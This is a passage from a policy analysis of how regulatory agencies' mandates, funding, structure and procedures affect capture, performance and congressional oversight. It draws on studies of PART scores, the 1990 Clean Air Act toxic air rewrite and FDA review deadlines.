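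Merging functions doesn't guarantee coordination either. Managers often put conflicting functions in separate divisions, and Carrigan and Poole note that different offices, professional backgrounds and computer systems can divide staff just as effectively. These barriers make each group's goals clearer, but they can also stop the groups from sharing information, which was the reason for combining the functions.

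Carrigan's argument therefore supports making an agency responsible for several functions or hazards when they require the same knowledge. It doesn't support adding a hazard that requires quite different expertise, or leaving the agency's duties vague.

### Hearing from rival industries

The companies in an industry usually care most about how government regulates it. The Texas Politics Project's teaching page *Three Theories Public Interest* illustrates this with oil and gas in Texas. In a 1992 article on the organisational design of agencies, the law professor Jonathan Macey argued that an agency regulating a single industry will hear mainly from one interest, while an agency regulating several will hear from rivals.

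An agency that regulates only coal-fired power stations may hear from their owners that a new filter would be ruinously expensive, and few outsiders have the engineers or the money to check. If the agency also regulates gas and wind power, it will hear from companies that would gain from a strict rule on coal and have good reason to dispute the figures. It will also have political allies if it decides against the coal companies.

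According to Stewart's *Madison's Nightmare*, James Madison hoped that the United States, as a large republic, would contain so many scattered factions that none could dominate it. Economy-wide laws may have a comparable effect on regulation. The law professor Nicholas Bagley noted in Senate testimony that after Congress passed several such laws on health and safety around 1970, it became much harder to argue that industries had acquired regulation for their own benefit.

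Macey's argument works only on issues where the industries disagree. Coal and gas companies have opposite interests in a rule about coal filters, but both would probably like fewer inspections and lower fines. Even when they disagree, neither represents the public. Lee cites the economist Gary Becker's theory that competition among pressure groups limits the damage they do. But he thinks that an agency with one clear goal may be easier to hold to account, and concludes that theory alone cannot show which kind of agency would regulate more efficiently. He suspects that an agency's design may protect it from capture better than the choice of what it regulates.

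Several narrow agencies may also be harder to capture than one broad agency because, as Gersen notes, an interest group has to spend more to win over all of them. This protection depends on overlapping powers, which allow one agency to act when another has been captured. If each agency alone regulates its own industry, that industry still has only one regulator to win over. Overlap can also tempt each agency to leave the work to the others. Gersen describes a model by Michael Ting in which overlap helps a legislature whose agencies want very different policies from its own, but makes results worse when the agencies already share the legislature's aims.

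Macey's reasoning supports a mandate that covers many industries, even if it is limited to one precisely defined hazard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, hears from makers of very different products, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hears mostly from one industry. If Macey and Lowi are both right, a vague mandate over a single industry is the riskiest combination, because the agency has a lot of discretion and no rival industry has much reason to contest its decisions.

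## The case that funding, structure and procedure matter more than the mandate

Advocates of narrow mandates and advocates of broad ones both assume that the mandate largely determines how an agency behaves. Other scholars put more weight on who pays for the agency, who appoints and dismisses its leaders, what its staff know and who checks their work. *Agency Design and Political Control* (2016) calls carefully chosen structures and procedures the "canonical answer" to the problem of controlling agencies, though it hints at doubts about that answer.

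Suppose two agencies have the same duty to prevent unreasonable risk from chemical plants. One gets its budget each year from legislators whose districts depend on the plants, and learns about accidents from the owners. The other has a steady income and its own inspectors, and publishes what they find. The two would probably regulate quite differently.

*Insulating Agencies* (Barkow 2010) describes four sources of industry influence. Companies can afford to watch an agency closely and sue over decisions they dislike. They can lobby and fund the legislators who control its budget. They are the most likely next employers of its officials, and they often hold the information it needs. An agency with a precise list of duties would still face all four pressures, because it would have to decide how strictly to enforce each duty.

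### Protection from dismissal

The traditional American defence against political pressure was the independent commission. Its members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. Barkow thought this protection useful but overrated. Presidents rarely need to dismiss officials they chose for their loyalty. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush took about 20 months on average to get majorities from their own parties on these commissions, which then tended to follow the president's priorities. Protection from dismissal also doesn't stop Congress from cutting a commission's budget. Carrigan and Poole report that many scholars consider an agency's control of its own funding more important than this protection.

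Most US regulators can no longer rely on this protection. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission and overruled the 1935 case that had allowed such limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, the law firm Gibson Dunn interprets the decision as covering multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve.

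The decision makes other safeguards in the United States more important, but it also weakens some of them. A president who dislikes how an agency's leader uses a research budget can now replace that leader. Safeguards that rely on state officials are less affected, because a president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general.

### Barkow's insulating features

Barkow proposes further features for agencies that face powerful interests on only one side of an issue. She calls these features "equalizing" insulators because they are meant to help an agency protect a poorly organised public.

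Funding an agency through compulsory industry fees is meant to stop politicians from using its budget as a threat. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, said Congress constantly threatened to cut the agency's funding if it pursued aggressive rules. But fees can make matters worse if companies can choose their regulator. Two federal banking agencies were funded by fees from banks and similar lenders, many of which could switch to another regulator fairly easily. The agencies competed for them by overriding state consumer-protection laws. The same danger arises if AI developers can choose the private auditors that some bills would have them pay. Carrigan and Poole note that some scholars fear fee funding encourages capture in general, but there is little evidence on this.

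Rules about personnel address loyalty and the lure of industry jobs. A requirement for scientific or professional expertise narrows the president's choice of leaders, and a ban on working for regulated companies afterwards makes leaders less tempted to please those companies. Members of the Federal Reserve Board who leave before their terms end, for example, cannot work for a member bank for two years. Strict bans can deter good candidates, although higher pay may help. Carrigan and Poole report that agencies led by career officials tend to perform better overall than those led by political appointees, which somewhat supports valuing expertise.

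Barkow also wants other enforcers to be able to act when an agency doesn't. Federal rules can set a minimum that states may exceed, and state attorneys general can enforce federal law. Voters elect most of these officials, who come from both parties, so at least some will probably be willing to challenge an industry with influence in Washington. New York's attorney general acted against widespread abuses in mutual-fund trading before the SEC did. This safeguard doesn't restrain an agency that is too strict.

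The last group of features helps an agency win public support. A research unit and the power to demand documents make it less dependent on industry for information. If its leaders can testify to Congress without White House clearance, they can publicise what they learn, and an ambitious politician may take up the issue. Barkow also favours a public advocate inside or alongside the agency. Studies of state utility regulation found lower rates where consumers had such an advocate. The regional Federal Reserve banks have directors who are supposed to represent the public, but member banks choose some of them, and most have demanding jobs elsewhere.

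Barkow leaves clear legal standards out of her analysis because they differ so much from one field to another. But she says that if Congress states clearly what an agency must do, no amount of lobbying can override it unless Congress changes the law. Her list is therefore better evidence that a good mandate is not enough than that the mandate matters less than funding, structure and procedure.

### Procedures that help and procedures that backfire

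Croley (2000), in *Public Interest Regulation*, thinks that agencies' decision-making procedures and their leaders' beliefs help explain why agencies sometimes serve the general public despite strong opposition from well-funded groups. His cases include the EPA's rules on ozone and fine particles and the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco. He chose cases that seemed hard to explain by interest-group pressure, so they show that such regulation is possible but not how common it is.

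Procedures meant to help the public can also help industry. When Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972, it required the agency to invite outsiders to draft its safety standards. Barkow recounts that drafting took so much money and time that industry groups dominated it. Congress also let anyone petition for a rule and gave the agency 120 days to answer. Petitions flooded in, many from companies that stood to gain from a particular standard. Congress later abolished the drafting process, and it removed the deadline in 1981.

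### Biber's remedies for neglected goals

An agency can fail at one of its goals even if no industry has captured it. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that agencies neglect goals that both interfere with their main goal and are hard for outsiders to measure. A goal with only one of these problems may still get attention.

The Food and Drug Administration must keep unsafe drugs off the market but also approve good ones quickly. An agency could reduce such conflicts by measuring the neglected goal better, but Biber doubts many will without outside pressure. Staff usually join because they care about the main goal, and habits formed around it are hard to change.

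He compares several remedies, each with its own cost.

| Remedy | Example | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Congress makes the decision itself | A law that settles how to trade one goal against another | Congress has limited time |
| Congress splits the agency | The division of the Atomic Energy Commission | Connected goals can be hard to separate |
| Congress orders the agency to measure the neglected goal | A duty to collect better data | Staff may resist |
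| Another agency comments ("agency as lobbyist") | Wildlife agencies monitoring the federal energy regulator | The deciding agency can ignore the comments |
| Another agency can block decisions, with the president's backing ("agency as regulator") | The White House budget office's review of rules | The president's time |
| Another agency can block decisions, with lawsuits as the threat ("agency as regulator") | The Fish and Wildlife Service under the Endangered Species Act | Litigation and delay |

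An agency that can only comment still has some influence, because its data can embarrass the deciding agency or help Congress judge it better. An agency that can block decisions is more likely to secure minimum protection for the neglected goal, but somebody must enforce its rulings.

Barkow would be suspicious of Biber's example of the White House budget office. She cites a congressional audit which found that the office's review led to significant changes in eight of twelve rules, so the office clearly has influence. But she thinks it tends to favour industry, because companies can lobby the White House as well as the agency. A second agency's power to block decisions protects whichever goal that agency pursues, which may not be the neglected one.

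### Advocates before a referee

In Biber's lobbyist model, the agency that hears the objections also makes the decision. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) separates these roles. Each side of a question has its own advocate, who looks for evidence, and a third party decides. *Advocates* compares this arrangement with a single investigator who looks for evidence on both sides.

Suppose a government must decide whether to tighten a safety rule, loosen it or leave it alone. A careful search has a 30 percent chance of finding evidence for tightening, and a separate search has the same chance of finding evidence for loosening. If only one search succeeds, the government makes the change that the evidence supports. If both or neither succeed, it leaves the rule alone. The government cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can base the searchers' rewards only on its final decision.

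A single investigator who earns a reward for any change has a 30 percent chance of getting it after one search. A second search raises the chance to only 42 percent, because the findings sometimes cancel out. Rewarding her for no change would be worse, because she could earn the reward by doing nothing.

Now suppose two advocates each earn a reward only if their own side wins. Each has a 30 percent chance of finding evidence and a 70 percent chance that the opponent finds none, so searching raises each advocate's chance of a reward by 21 percentage points. The single investigator's reward would have to be 1.75 times as large as an advocate's to make her second search equally worthwhile. If each search succeeded half the time, her second search would not raise her chance of a reward at all, and no reward based on the decision would persuade her to do both.

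Advocates have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side, so the arrangement depends on an opponent who can find that evidence and a referee who can understand it. If one side has far more money, the referee will hear a lopsided case. Barkow's public advocate is meant to address this problem.

The model is also partly an argument for narrow mandates, because each agency can act as an advocate only if the legislature gives it one cause. This weakens the model's support for the claim that structure matters more than the mandate.

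### Whether structure can rescue a bad mandate

Good structure can make up for vague wording more easily than for a missing power. Expert staff with secure funding and good data can work out what "unreasonable risk" means in practice and defend their reading, but no amount of money lets them regulate a hazard that their mandate's closed list leaves out.

Barkow's main evidence that structure matters is the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Its commissioners were protected from dismissal and had, on paper, wide powers. But its budget fell by 60 percent after inflation between 1975 and 1990, and it issued only seven safety standards in its first ten years. Barkow mainly blames the lack of money and staff, but the agency also had a vague mandate covering about 10,000 products, so its record cannot show how a narrower agency would have done on the same budget.

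Wilson would have questioned the emphasis on money as well as law. In a passage that Carrigan and Poole quote, he wrote that an agency's success "has less to do with finances, client populations, or legal arrangements" than with how it organises its work. Carrigan and Poole likewise conclude that structure doesn't fully determine a regulator's performance, and that good managers can offset some structural faults.

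Structural reform is also hard to achieve once an agency exists. Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow, points out that voters rarely reward it and that the regulated industry has strong reasons to fight it. He adds that even a well-designed agency can be captured, so he proposes a separate body to investigate capture across the government. Congress's own auditors usually work at the request of committees that may be contributing to capture. Inspectors general know their agencies well but mainly look for fraud and waste.

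Bagley's investigators would still have to prove that capture caused a weak rule, which might instead result from too little money, too little legal authority or a sensible view of the costs. The mandate's wording still matters because a clear mandate would help them prove it.

A legislature can also write much of the structure into the mandate, since a mandate includes powers as well as purposes. Congress did this in 2010 for the new consumer finance bureau. The law gave the bureau a share of the Federal Reserve's budget, a research unit and the right to testify without clearance, and it let state attorneys general enforce the bureau's rules. But it allowed a council made up mostly of other financial regulators to reject those rules by a two-thirds vote if they threatened the safety of the financial system. Barkow considered this veto the greatest limit on the bureau's independence.

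Officials may still choose not to use the funding the law gives them. The director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decides how much money the bureau needs, up to a cap. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. Congress could have prevented this by fixing the sum in the statute, but a hostile director could still have left the money unspent.

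## Whether a narrower mandate makes performance better and easier to measure

If the case for a narrow mandate is right, agencies with fewer and clearer tasks should do better work, and outsiders should find that work easier to judge. Researchers have tested the first claim on large samples of US federal agencies and found that agencies with clearer goals tend to perform better, as do agencies that don't mix regulation with other jobs. But this is weak evidence about how to word a statute, because none of the studies compares agencies with vague mandates to agencies with closed lists of hazards. The best evidence on that choice comes from a single law on toxic air pollution, which Congress rewrote in 1990 after twenty years of slow progress.

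### Four kinds of goal ambiguity

Scholars had long asserted that government agencies have vague goals and suffer for it, but few had measured either the vagueness or the harm. Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, set out to measure the vagueness in 115 federal agencies, with a separate measure for each of their four kinds of goal ambiguity. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, reused their data and explains most of the measures. (This is not the Lee who criticised the core mission model.)

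| Kind of ambiguity | What is unclear | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comprehension | What the mission statement means | How hard the statement is to read |
| Directive | What staff should do to carry out the mission | Pages of agency rules for each page of statute |
| Evaluative | Whether the agency is succeeding | Share of performance indicators that are subjective or count workload instead of results |
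| Priority | Which goals come first | Number of long-term goals and annual targets |

Directive ambiguity is the measure that comes closest to the wording of a mandate. Chun and Rainey calculated it by dividing the pages of rules each agency had issued, as of 2000, by the pages of statute it administered. They assumed that a vague law forces an agency to write more rules to explain it. But an agency may also write many rules because its subject is complicated or because Congress ordered it to. An agency that neglects a vague duty may write hardly any rules about it, which would make the duty look clear on this measure.

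The evaluative measure is more convincing. Chun and Rainey took the indicators from plans and reports that the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to write. For a mine regulator, the number of inspections would be a workload indicator and the number of miners killed would be a results indicator. Sorting indicators takes judgment, but when a second person independently sorted those of 20 agencies, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91 (the maximum is 1).

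Priority ambiguity is a count of an agency's goals, so it doesn't reflect whether they conflict. An agency with twenty compatible goals would score as more ambiguous than one with two contradictory goals.

According to Lee's summary of the results, regulators had more directive and evaluative ambiguity than other agencies, but less priority ambiguity. The typical regulator therefore had relatively few goals, but its instructions were loose and its results were hard to measure. Giving it fewer goals would do little to fix either problem.

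### Clearer goals and better results

In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) then compared these scores with federal employees' answers to a 2000 survey about managers' effectiveness, attention to customers, productivity and work quality. Agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity did worse on all four measures, after the researchers controlled for many other differences. Priority ambiguity was clearly linked only to less effective management.

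Loose instructions and unmeasurable results may thus do more damage than a long list of goals. This gives some support to Lowi's complaint about vague laws, although he was more concerned with democracy and organised interests than with productivity.

However, the survey recorded employees' opinions of their own agencies. People who can see their results in published figures may be more confident about their work without doing it any better. A well-run agency may also be better at choosing indicators, in which case good performance would produce clear goals. Political conflict may also cause both unclear goals and poor performance, since Lee found more evaluative and priority ambiguity in agencies that received more attention from Congress, the president and the media.

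Later researchers used PART scores instead of employees' opinions. These were ratings from 0 to 100 that the White House budget office gave to federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. Examiners used a fixed set of questions about each programme's design, planning, management and results, with results counting for half of the score. By early 2007 they had rated about 1,000 programmes, covering nearly the whole federal government.

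Jung, in *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, used these ratings to study 767 programmes. He looked at whether each programme had specific targets, a clear timetable for meeting them, and measures that allowed anyone to evaluate it. Programmes that were less clear in any of these respects had lower scores. Jung's later article, *Extending the Theory of Goal Ambiguity to Programs* (2014), found the same pattern after taking account of other influences and biases.

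Part of this link is built into the questionnaire. The budget office's examiners asked whether a programme had specific measures that focused on outcomes and ambitious targets with dates. A programme with vague targets could lose points for vagueness even if its work was excellent.

Jung partly avoided this problem by calculating how many of its goals each of 97 agencies had achieved. Agencies with clearer goals achieved more of them. But this measure rewards agencies for setting themselves easy targets. In 2004, for example, the White House examiners' review *Toxic Air Pollutants* noted that the EPA's programme for these pollutants had already met its targets, mostly because of rules the EPA had issued earlier. It also warned that changes in measurement had made comparisons with the original baseline unreliable.

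### Regulators with a second job

Carrigan used PART scores to study the effect of a different kind of breadth, combining regulation with other functions. He covered 144 federal agencies and used only the results scores, since good planning doesn't help the public unless it produces results. He averaged each agency's programme scores, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets. He classed an agency as a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type.

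| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Mean score for results |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only non-regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 |
| Runs only regulatory programmes | 11 | 63.3 |
| Multiple-purpose regulator | 38 | 47.9 |

The 106 agencies that didn't mix the two kinds of programme averaged 56.9, 9 points more than the multiple-purpose regulators. If there were no difference between the groups, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time (p = 0.017). When Carrigan controlled for each agency's budget and political leaning, the gap was about 9.5 points. It was the same size when he compared agencies within the same government department.

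These estimates are fairly imprecise. With the controls for budget and politics, the data are compatible with a gap of about 2 to 17 points. The two groups also overlap a great deal. If scores within each group are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen multiple-purpose regulator would outscore a randomly chosen agency from the other group about 37 percent of the time.

For a legislature designing a regulator, the most useful comparison is between agencies that only regulate and regulators that also have a second job. The gap here is larger, with the agencies that only regulate doing better by about 15 points, but there were only 11 of them. Their average has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so it's hard to say how much better they did.

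In Carrigan's figures, multiple-purpose regulators averaged 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on their others, so both kinds did about equally badly. This doesn't fit critics' usual claim that the second job crowds out regulation. Examiners don't seem to have simply given regulation low marks either, because the agencies that only regulated had the highest average.

Carrigan also asked whether mixing any two functions does similar harm. For each of six other types of programme, such as grants, loans and research, he compared agencies that combined that type with something else against the rest. Only one combination, services provided directly by federal employees with other programmes, had a statistically significant negative effect. He concludes that mixing functions isn't generally harmful. That may be too confident, because agencies with three of the other five combinations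 also scored 4 to 8 points lower, though the data were too noisy to distinguish these differences from chance.

### How much goal ambiguity explains

Carrigan next tested whether multiple-purpose regulators do worse because their goals are less clear. He used a large survey from 2006 and 2008 that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities. In multiple-purpose regulators, 29 percent of staff strongly agreed that they did, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. Agencies where this share was 7 percentage points higher tended to score about 4 points higher for results.

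Goal ambiguity explains only a small part of the gap. When Carrigan added the survey answers to his analysis, the gap fell from 9.5 points to 8.2, or by about 14 percent. When he compared agencies within the same department, the answers explained almost none of the gap. One survey question is a crude measure of ambiguity, so ambiguity could matter more than these results suggest, but most of the gap needs another explanation.

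In *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, Carrigan (2018) found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same target. Japan's nuclear safety regulator, for instance, belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and critics blamed this arrangement after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Staff in agencies with such conflicts were less certain how their work related to the agency's priorities, which helps explain the agencies' worse performance.

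This finding supports stopping agencies from both helping and restraining the same companies, which is a more specific reform than narrowing mandates in general. An agency that lends money to power stations and also inspects them has this conflict, but one that inspects both power stations and toy factories doesn't. A legislature could take away the first agency's lending and leave its duty to inspect as broad or as vague as before. Congress did something similar when it split the Atomic Energy Commission. Carrigan warns that milder remedies, such as ranking the goals or separating the functions inside the agency, have their own risks.

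### The limits of PART scores

The scores came from President George W. Bush's budget office, and agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher. In Carrigan's analysis, the expected score for an agency about as conservative as the Department of the Interior was 11 points higher than for one about as liberal as the Department of Labor. That difference is larger than the gap between multiple-purpose regulators and other agencies. Carrigan controlled for political leaning, but he often used one measure for a whole department, even though its agencies could differ.

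The examiners' scores also reflected their views about what makes a good law. They marked down the EPA's toxic air programme because its statute didn't let the agency choose the rules with the greatest net benefits. An agency could therefore lose points for doing what Congress had told it to do. This makes PART scores doubtful evidence for comparing precise and vague mandates, since a precise mandate often removes the flexibility that the examiners wanted.

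Carrigan's results are also correlations, and the low scores may partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks that legislatures combine. But if the government had already broken up the worst of these agencies, the scores of those that remain would overstate how well agencies with combined tasks perform.

Above all, Carrigan measured mixed functions rather than vague wording.

### A general duty that Congress replaced with a list

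Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act covers hazardous air pollutants, such as asbestos and benzene, that can cause cancer and other serious illnesses. The 1970 version gave the EPA a general duty to decide which substances counted as hazardous and to set a standard for each that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect public health".

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) explains that the EPA had to assess a pollutant's health risk before setting a limit. This was especially difficult for carcinogens with no known safe concentration. On a strict reading, an ample margin of safety from such a substance might have required factories to emit none of it. By 1990 the EPA had listed eight pollutants and completed standards for seven. Its own studies suggested that toxic air pollution might be causing 1,000 to 3,000 cancer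 deaths a year, according to the agency's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary Title III*.

In 1990 Congress put a list of 189 pollutants into the law and set deadlines for regulating their sources. The EPA now had to group similar facilities, such as cement works, into categories and require all large sources in a category to control their emissions at least as well as its cleanest plants did. It no longer had to show how dangerous a pollutant was before limiting it. Eight years after setting each standard, it had to assess the remaining health risk and tighten the standard if necessary.

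The number of standards rose sharply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Clean Air Act* (2006) that the EPA had issued 96 standards under the programme between 1993 and 2004, covering all 158 categories of large sources. A senior EPA official told GAO that the agency had never issued so many standards for one programme in such a short time. By 2026, the Congressional Research Service had counted final standards for more than 230 categories of large and small sources.

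These numbers aren't directly comparable with the seven from before 1990, because the early standards each covered one pollutant and the later ones covered types of facility. But the pace changed too much for this difference in counting to explain it.

The EPA nevertheless missed almost all of its deadlines. GAO's figures describe the position in April 2006.

| Required action | Total | Done on time | Done late | Overdue | Not yet due |
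|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for categories of large sources | 158 | 4 | 154 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews of remaining health risk | 96 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 75 |
| Reviews of control technology | 96 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 75 |
| Standards for categories of small sources | 70 | 0 | 16 | 54 | 0 |
| Vehicles and fuels | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports, studies and other tasks | 31 | 8 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 453 | 12 | 202 | 89 | 150 |

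Of the 303 actions already due, the EPA had completed 12 on time, or about 4 percent. Standards for 63 of the 158 categories of large sources came more than two years late. The agency had a better record of completing actions under the 1990 amendments more broadly. An earlier GAO report, also called *Clean Air Act* (2005), found that it had completed 404 of the 452 actions required under three parts of the amendments, though many were late.

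The rewrite is good evidence that a legislature can get a stalled agency to act, but it doesn't show that the list alone was responsible, because Congress introduced the list, the deadlines and the easier legal test at the same time. The easier test may have mattered most, because it removed the need for a risk assessment before each standard. Political support had probably grown too, since Congress was unlikely to rewrite the law so thoroughly if it was content with the old pace.

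The case is not an argument for a short list either. The 1990 mandate was precise but also very long, and the missed deadlines are roughly what Tirole would predict for an agency with more tasks than it can handle. The toxic air programme received 18 or 19 percent of the EPA's clean-air funding from 2000 to 2003, but only 12 percent in 2005. EPA officials prioritised other programmes, such as those against smog, because they thought these could do more for human health. If they were right, neglecting some deadlines may have been sensible. A listed duty commits the agency to the legislature's priorities, which may not be the greatest dangers.

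The list also became outdated. Congress told the EPA to review it periodically and add new pollutants where necessary, but GAO found in 2006 that the agency hadn't done so, despite evidence that potentially harmful chemicals remained unregulated. The EPA removed four substances between 1996 and 2005 but didn't add one until 2022, when it listed the solvent 1-bromopropane. A general power to update a list may therefore be of little use if the agency can put off using it. Several of the state programmes GAO examined had systematic ways of looking for new hazards, while the EPA mostly waited for outsiders to petition it.

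### Counting standards and counting cancers

The 1990 law made it much easier to measure whether the EPA had done its required work on time. GAO could sort 453 required actions into those the agency had completed on time, completed late or not completed, which would have made little sense under the 1970 duty. By 2006, legislators could learn that the agency was late with nearly all of them. But GAO also found that the EPA had no reliable data on how far its standards had reduced health risks, so legislators could not learn how many cancers the agency had prevented.

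Several problems stood in the way. The EPA would have had to estimate the effects of small changes in exposure to 187 chemicals. It lacked good data on emissions and generally didn't require factories or states to report them in a standard form. Its inspection records didn't help much either, because inspectors often chose facilities they already suspected of breaking the rules, so the results couldn't show whether the rest were following them.

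Costs were easier to estimate. The EPA calculated that 21 of the standards would cost industry $780 million in 2000, but it had no comparable estimate of the health benefits. Even so, the White House examiners wrote in 2004 that the law's technology standards had "generated costs in excess of benefits". It's hard to see how they could have known this for the programme as a whole, since GAO found two years later that the EPA still lacked the data to assess the programme's benefits.

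The examiners did consider the 1990 structure more effective than the 1970 one. They cited an EPA estimate that toxic emissions would have risen by 36 percent between 1990 and 2007 without the programmes the 1990 law required. The estimate suggests a benefit, but it is the agency's own projection of emissions, and some chemicals can be far more dangerous per tonne than others.

A list of actions can also draw attention to the more manageable part of a problem. By 2004 the EPA had finished its standards for large facilities, but by 2006 it had regulated only 16 of the 70 categories of small sources, such as dry cleaners. Small sources emitted 30 percent of toxic air pollution in 2002, and large facilities emitted 20 percent. EPA officials said that regulating the large facilities had dealt with the greatest risks. They may have been right, especially since the large facilities' share in 2002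 reflected several years of tighter rules, but the agency didn't have the data to prove it.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

Deadlines can also affect the quality of an agency's decisions. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency commits to deciding most applications within a set time. Anyone can count how many decisions it makes on schedule, but a mistake about a drug's safety may not come to light until many patients have taken it, perhaps years later.

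*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, found that FDA approvals bunched together in the weeks before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. Companies more often had to withdraw them from sale or add severe warnings. The three researchers later published a correction to their data, so the effect sizes in the original article are not reliable. But *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found both the bunching and the higher rate of safety problems.

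The career-concerns model would predict this distortion for an official with one clear task and one obscure one. The law didn't force the FDA to approve anything, because the agency could have met a deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence. But a reviewer who still has a doubt two weeks before the deadline has less time to resolve it, and may face a company that expects an answer.

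Part of the explanation is probably that reviewers take longest over the most difficult drugs, which would cause more safety problems whenever the FDA approved them. But drugs approved after their deadlines had taken even longer, and they were in the comparison group, which had the lower rate of problems.

The EPA usually missed its deadlines, while the FDA worked hard to meet its own, perhaps because the fees came up for renewal every five years and the companies that paid them wanted quick decisions. A legislator who judged the agencies only by punctuality would have rated the FDA far higher. Patients also got effective new drugs sooner because of the FDA's deadlines, but the studies of safety problems don't establish whether that benefit outweighed the harm.

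## Whether legislatures oversee agencies better when duties are listed

After Congress listed the EPA's duties on toxic air pollution in 1990, congressional auditors could count the deadlines the agency missed. The counts gave legislators better information, but they still had to read it, agree on what they wanted and get the agency to respond. Research on Congress suggests that these steps often fail for reasons that have little to do with a statute's wording.

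*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long disagreement about how much control legislators have over agencies. Some scholars concluded that delegation amounts to abdication, because expert officials can mislead legislators, while others assumed that oversight prevents this. If officials do mislead legislators, listing an agency's duties should help, because a legislator needs little expertise to check whether the agency met a deadline.

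### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two kinds of congressional oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations of legislative goals. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and organised groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and to complain to the agency, the courts or Congress.

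The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives examples of both patrol and alarm oversight. Subcommittees patrol every year by questioning ag

ency leaders about their agencies' budgets and performance. The alarm example is from 2014, when journalists and an inspector general reported long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and the deaths of some patients on the waiting lists. Members of both parties investigated, and Congress passed a law in response.

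Legislators tend to prefer waiting for outsiders to raise alarms. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's point that oversight takes time and effort but wins few votes. Responding to a scandal, by contrast, attracts headlines. Outsiders can also watch far more of an agency's work than a committee's staff could.

How much patrolling Congress still does is less clear. MacDonald (2023), in *The Rise and Fall of Congressional Oversight of the Bureaucracy*, studied one House committee from 1969 to 2018 and found that its oversight fell substantially from the late 1980s, as its hearings increasingly examined policies instead of what officials were doing. But Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, used a broader definition of oversight and found that Congress does much more of it than scholars had thought.

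### Harms that nobody reports

An alarm works only if someone notices the problem and can get a legislator to listen. Patients know when they have waited months for an appointment, but people who live near a chemical plant usually can't tell whether a regulator has checked its safety valves, and they may not find out until there is an explosion. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees respond to agency failures as well as to complaints from dissatisfied groups. When the failure is a rare disaster, this response comes too late for the victims.

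Suppose an agency is supposed to inspect 200 chemical plants each year but has skipped 20, and each skipped plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident that year. A committee that waits for an accident at one of the skipped plants has about a 2 percent chance of learning of the problem within the year. If its auditors instead check the records of 20 randomly chosen plants, they have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one missed inspection.

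That result depends on a rule that requires yearly inspections. If the statute only tells the agency to prevent unreasonable risk, the auditors may find that nobody inspected a plant, but they can't be sure the agency did anything wrong. The agency may reply that the plant was low-risk, and the committee would need its own engineers to judge that answer. A list of duties therefore makes patrols much easier, but it may also lead the auditors to ignore any hazard that isn't on it.

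Listed duties can also create earlier alarms. If an agency must publish its inspections, a local newspaper can report a missed one before anybody is hurt. Congress can also require a report after a particular event, such as a near miss at a plant, and some frontier AI bills include similar requirements. Companies and agencies may still fail to recognise a warning sign, or may hide it.

Without such duties, complaints about a safety agency are likely to come mostly from the companies it regulates, which notice the burden of strict regulation immediately and can afford to lobby against it. People endangered by lax regulation may not know they have anything to complain about. A committee that relies on alarms could therefore hear for years that an agency is too strict, and learn that it was too lenient only after a disaster.

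More patrols would help correct this. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes Elaine Kamarck's proposal for a new office that would warn Congress early about failures inside agencies. She proposed it because she thinks Congress has become less willing to patrol. The office's work would be easier if statutes set out what agencies had to do and by when, but it would also need experts who could look for dangers the statutes didn't mention.

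### Controls set in advance

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) saw oversight and administrative procedures as two ways for Congress to deal with the problem of handing decisions to officials it can't watch closely. Congress can monitor officials and reward or punish them, and it can also set procedures in advance that control how they make decisions.

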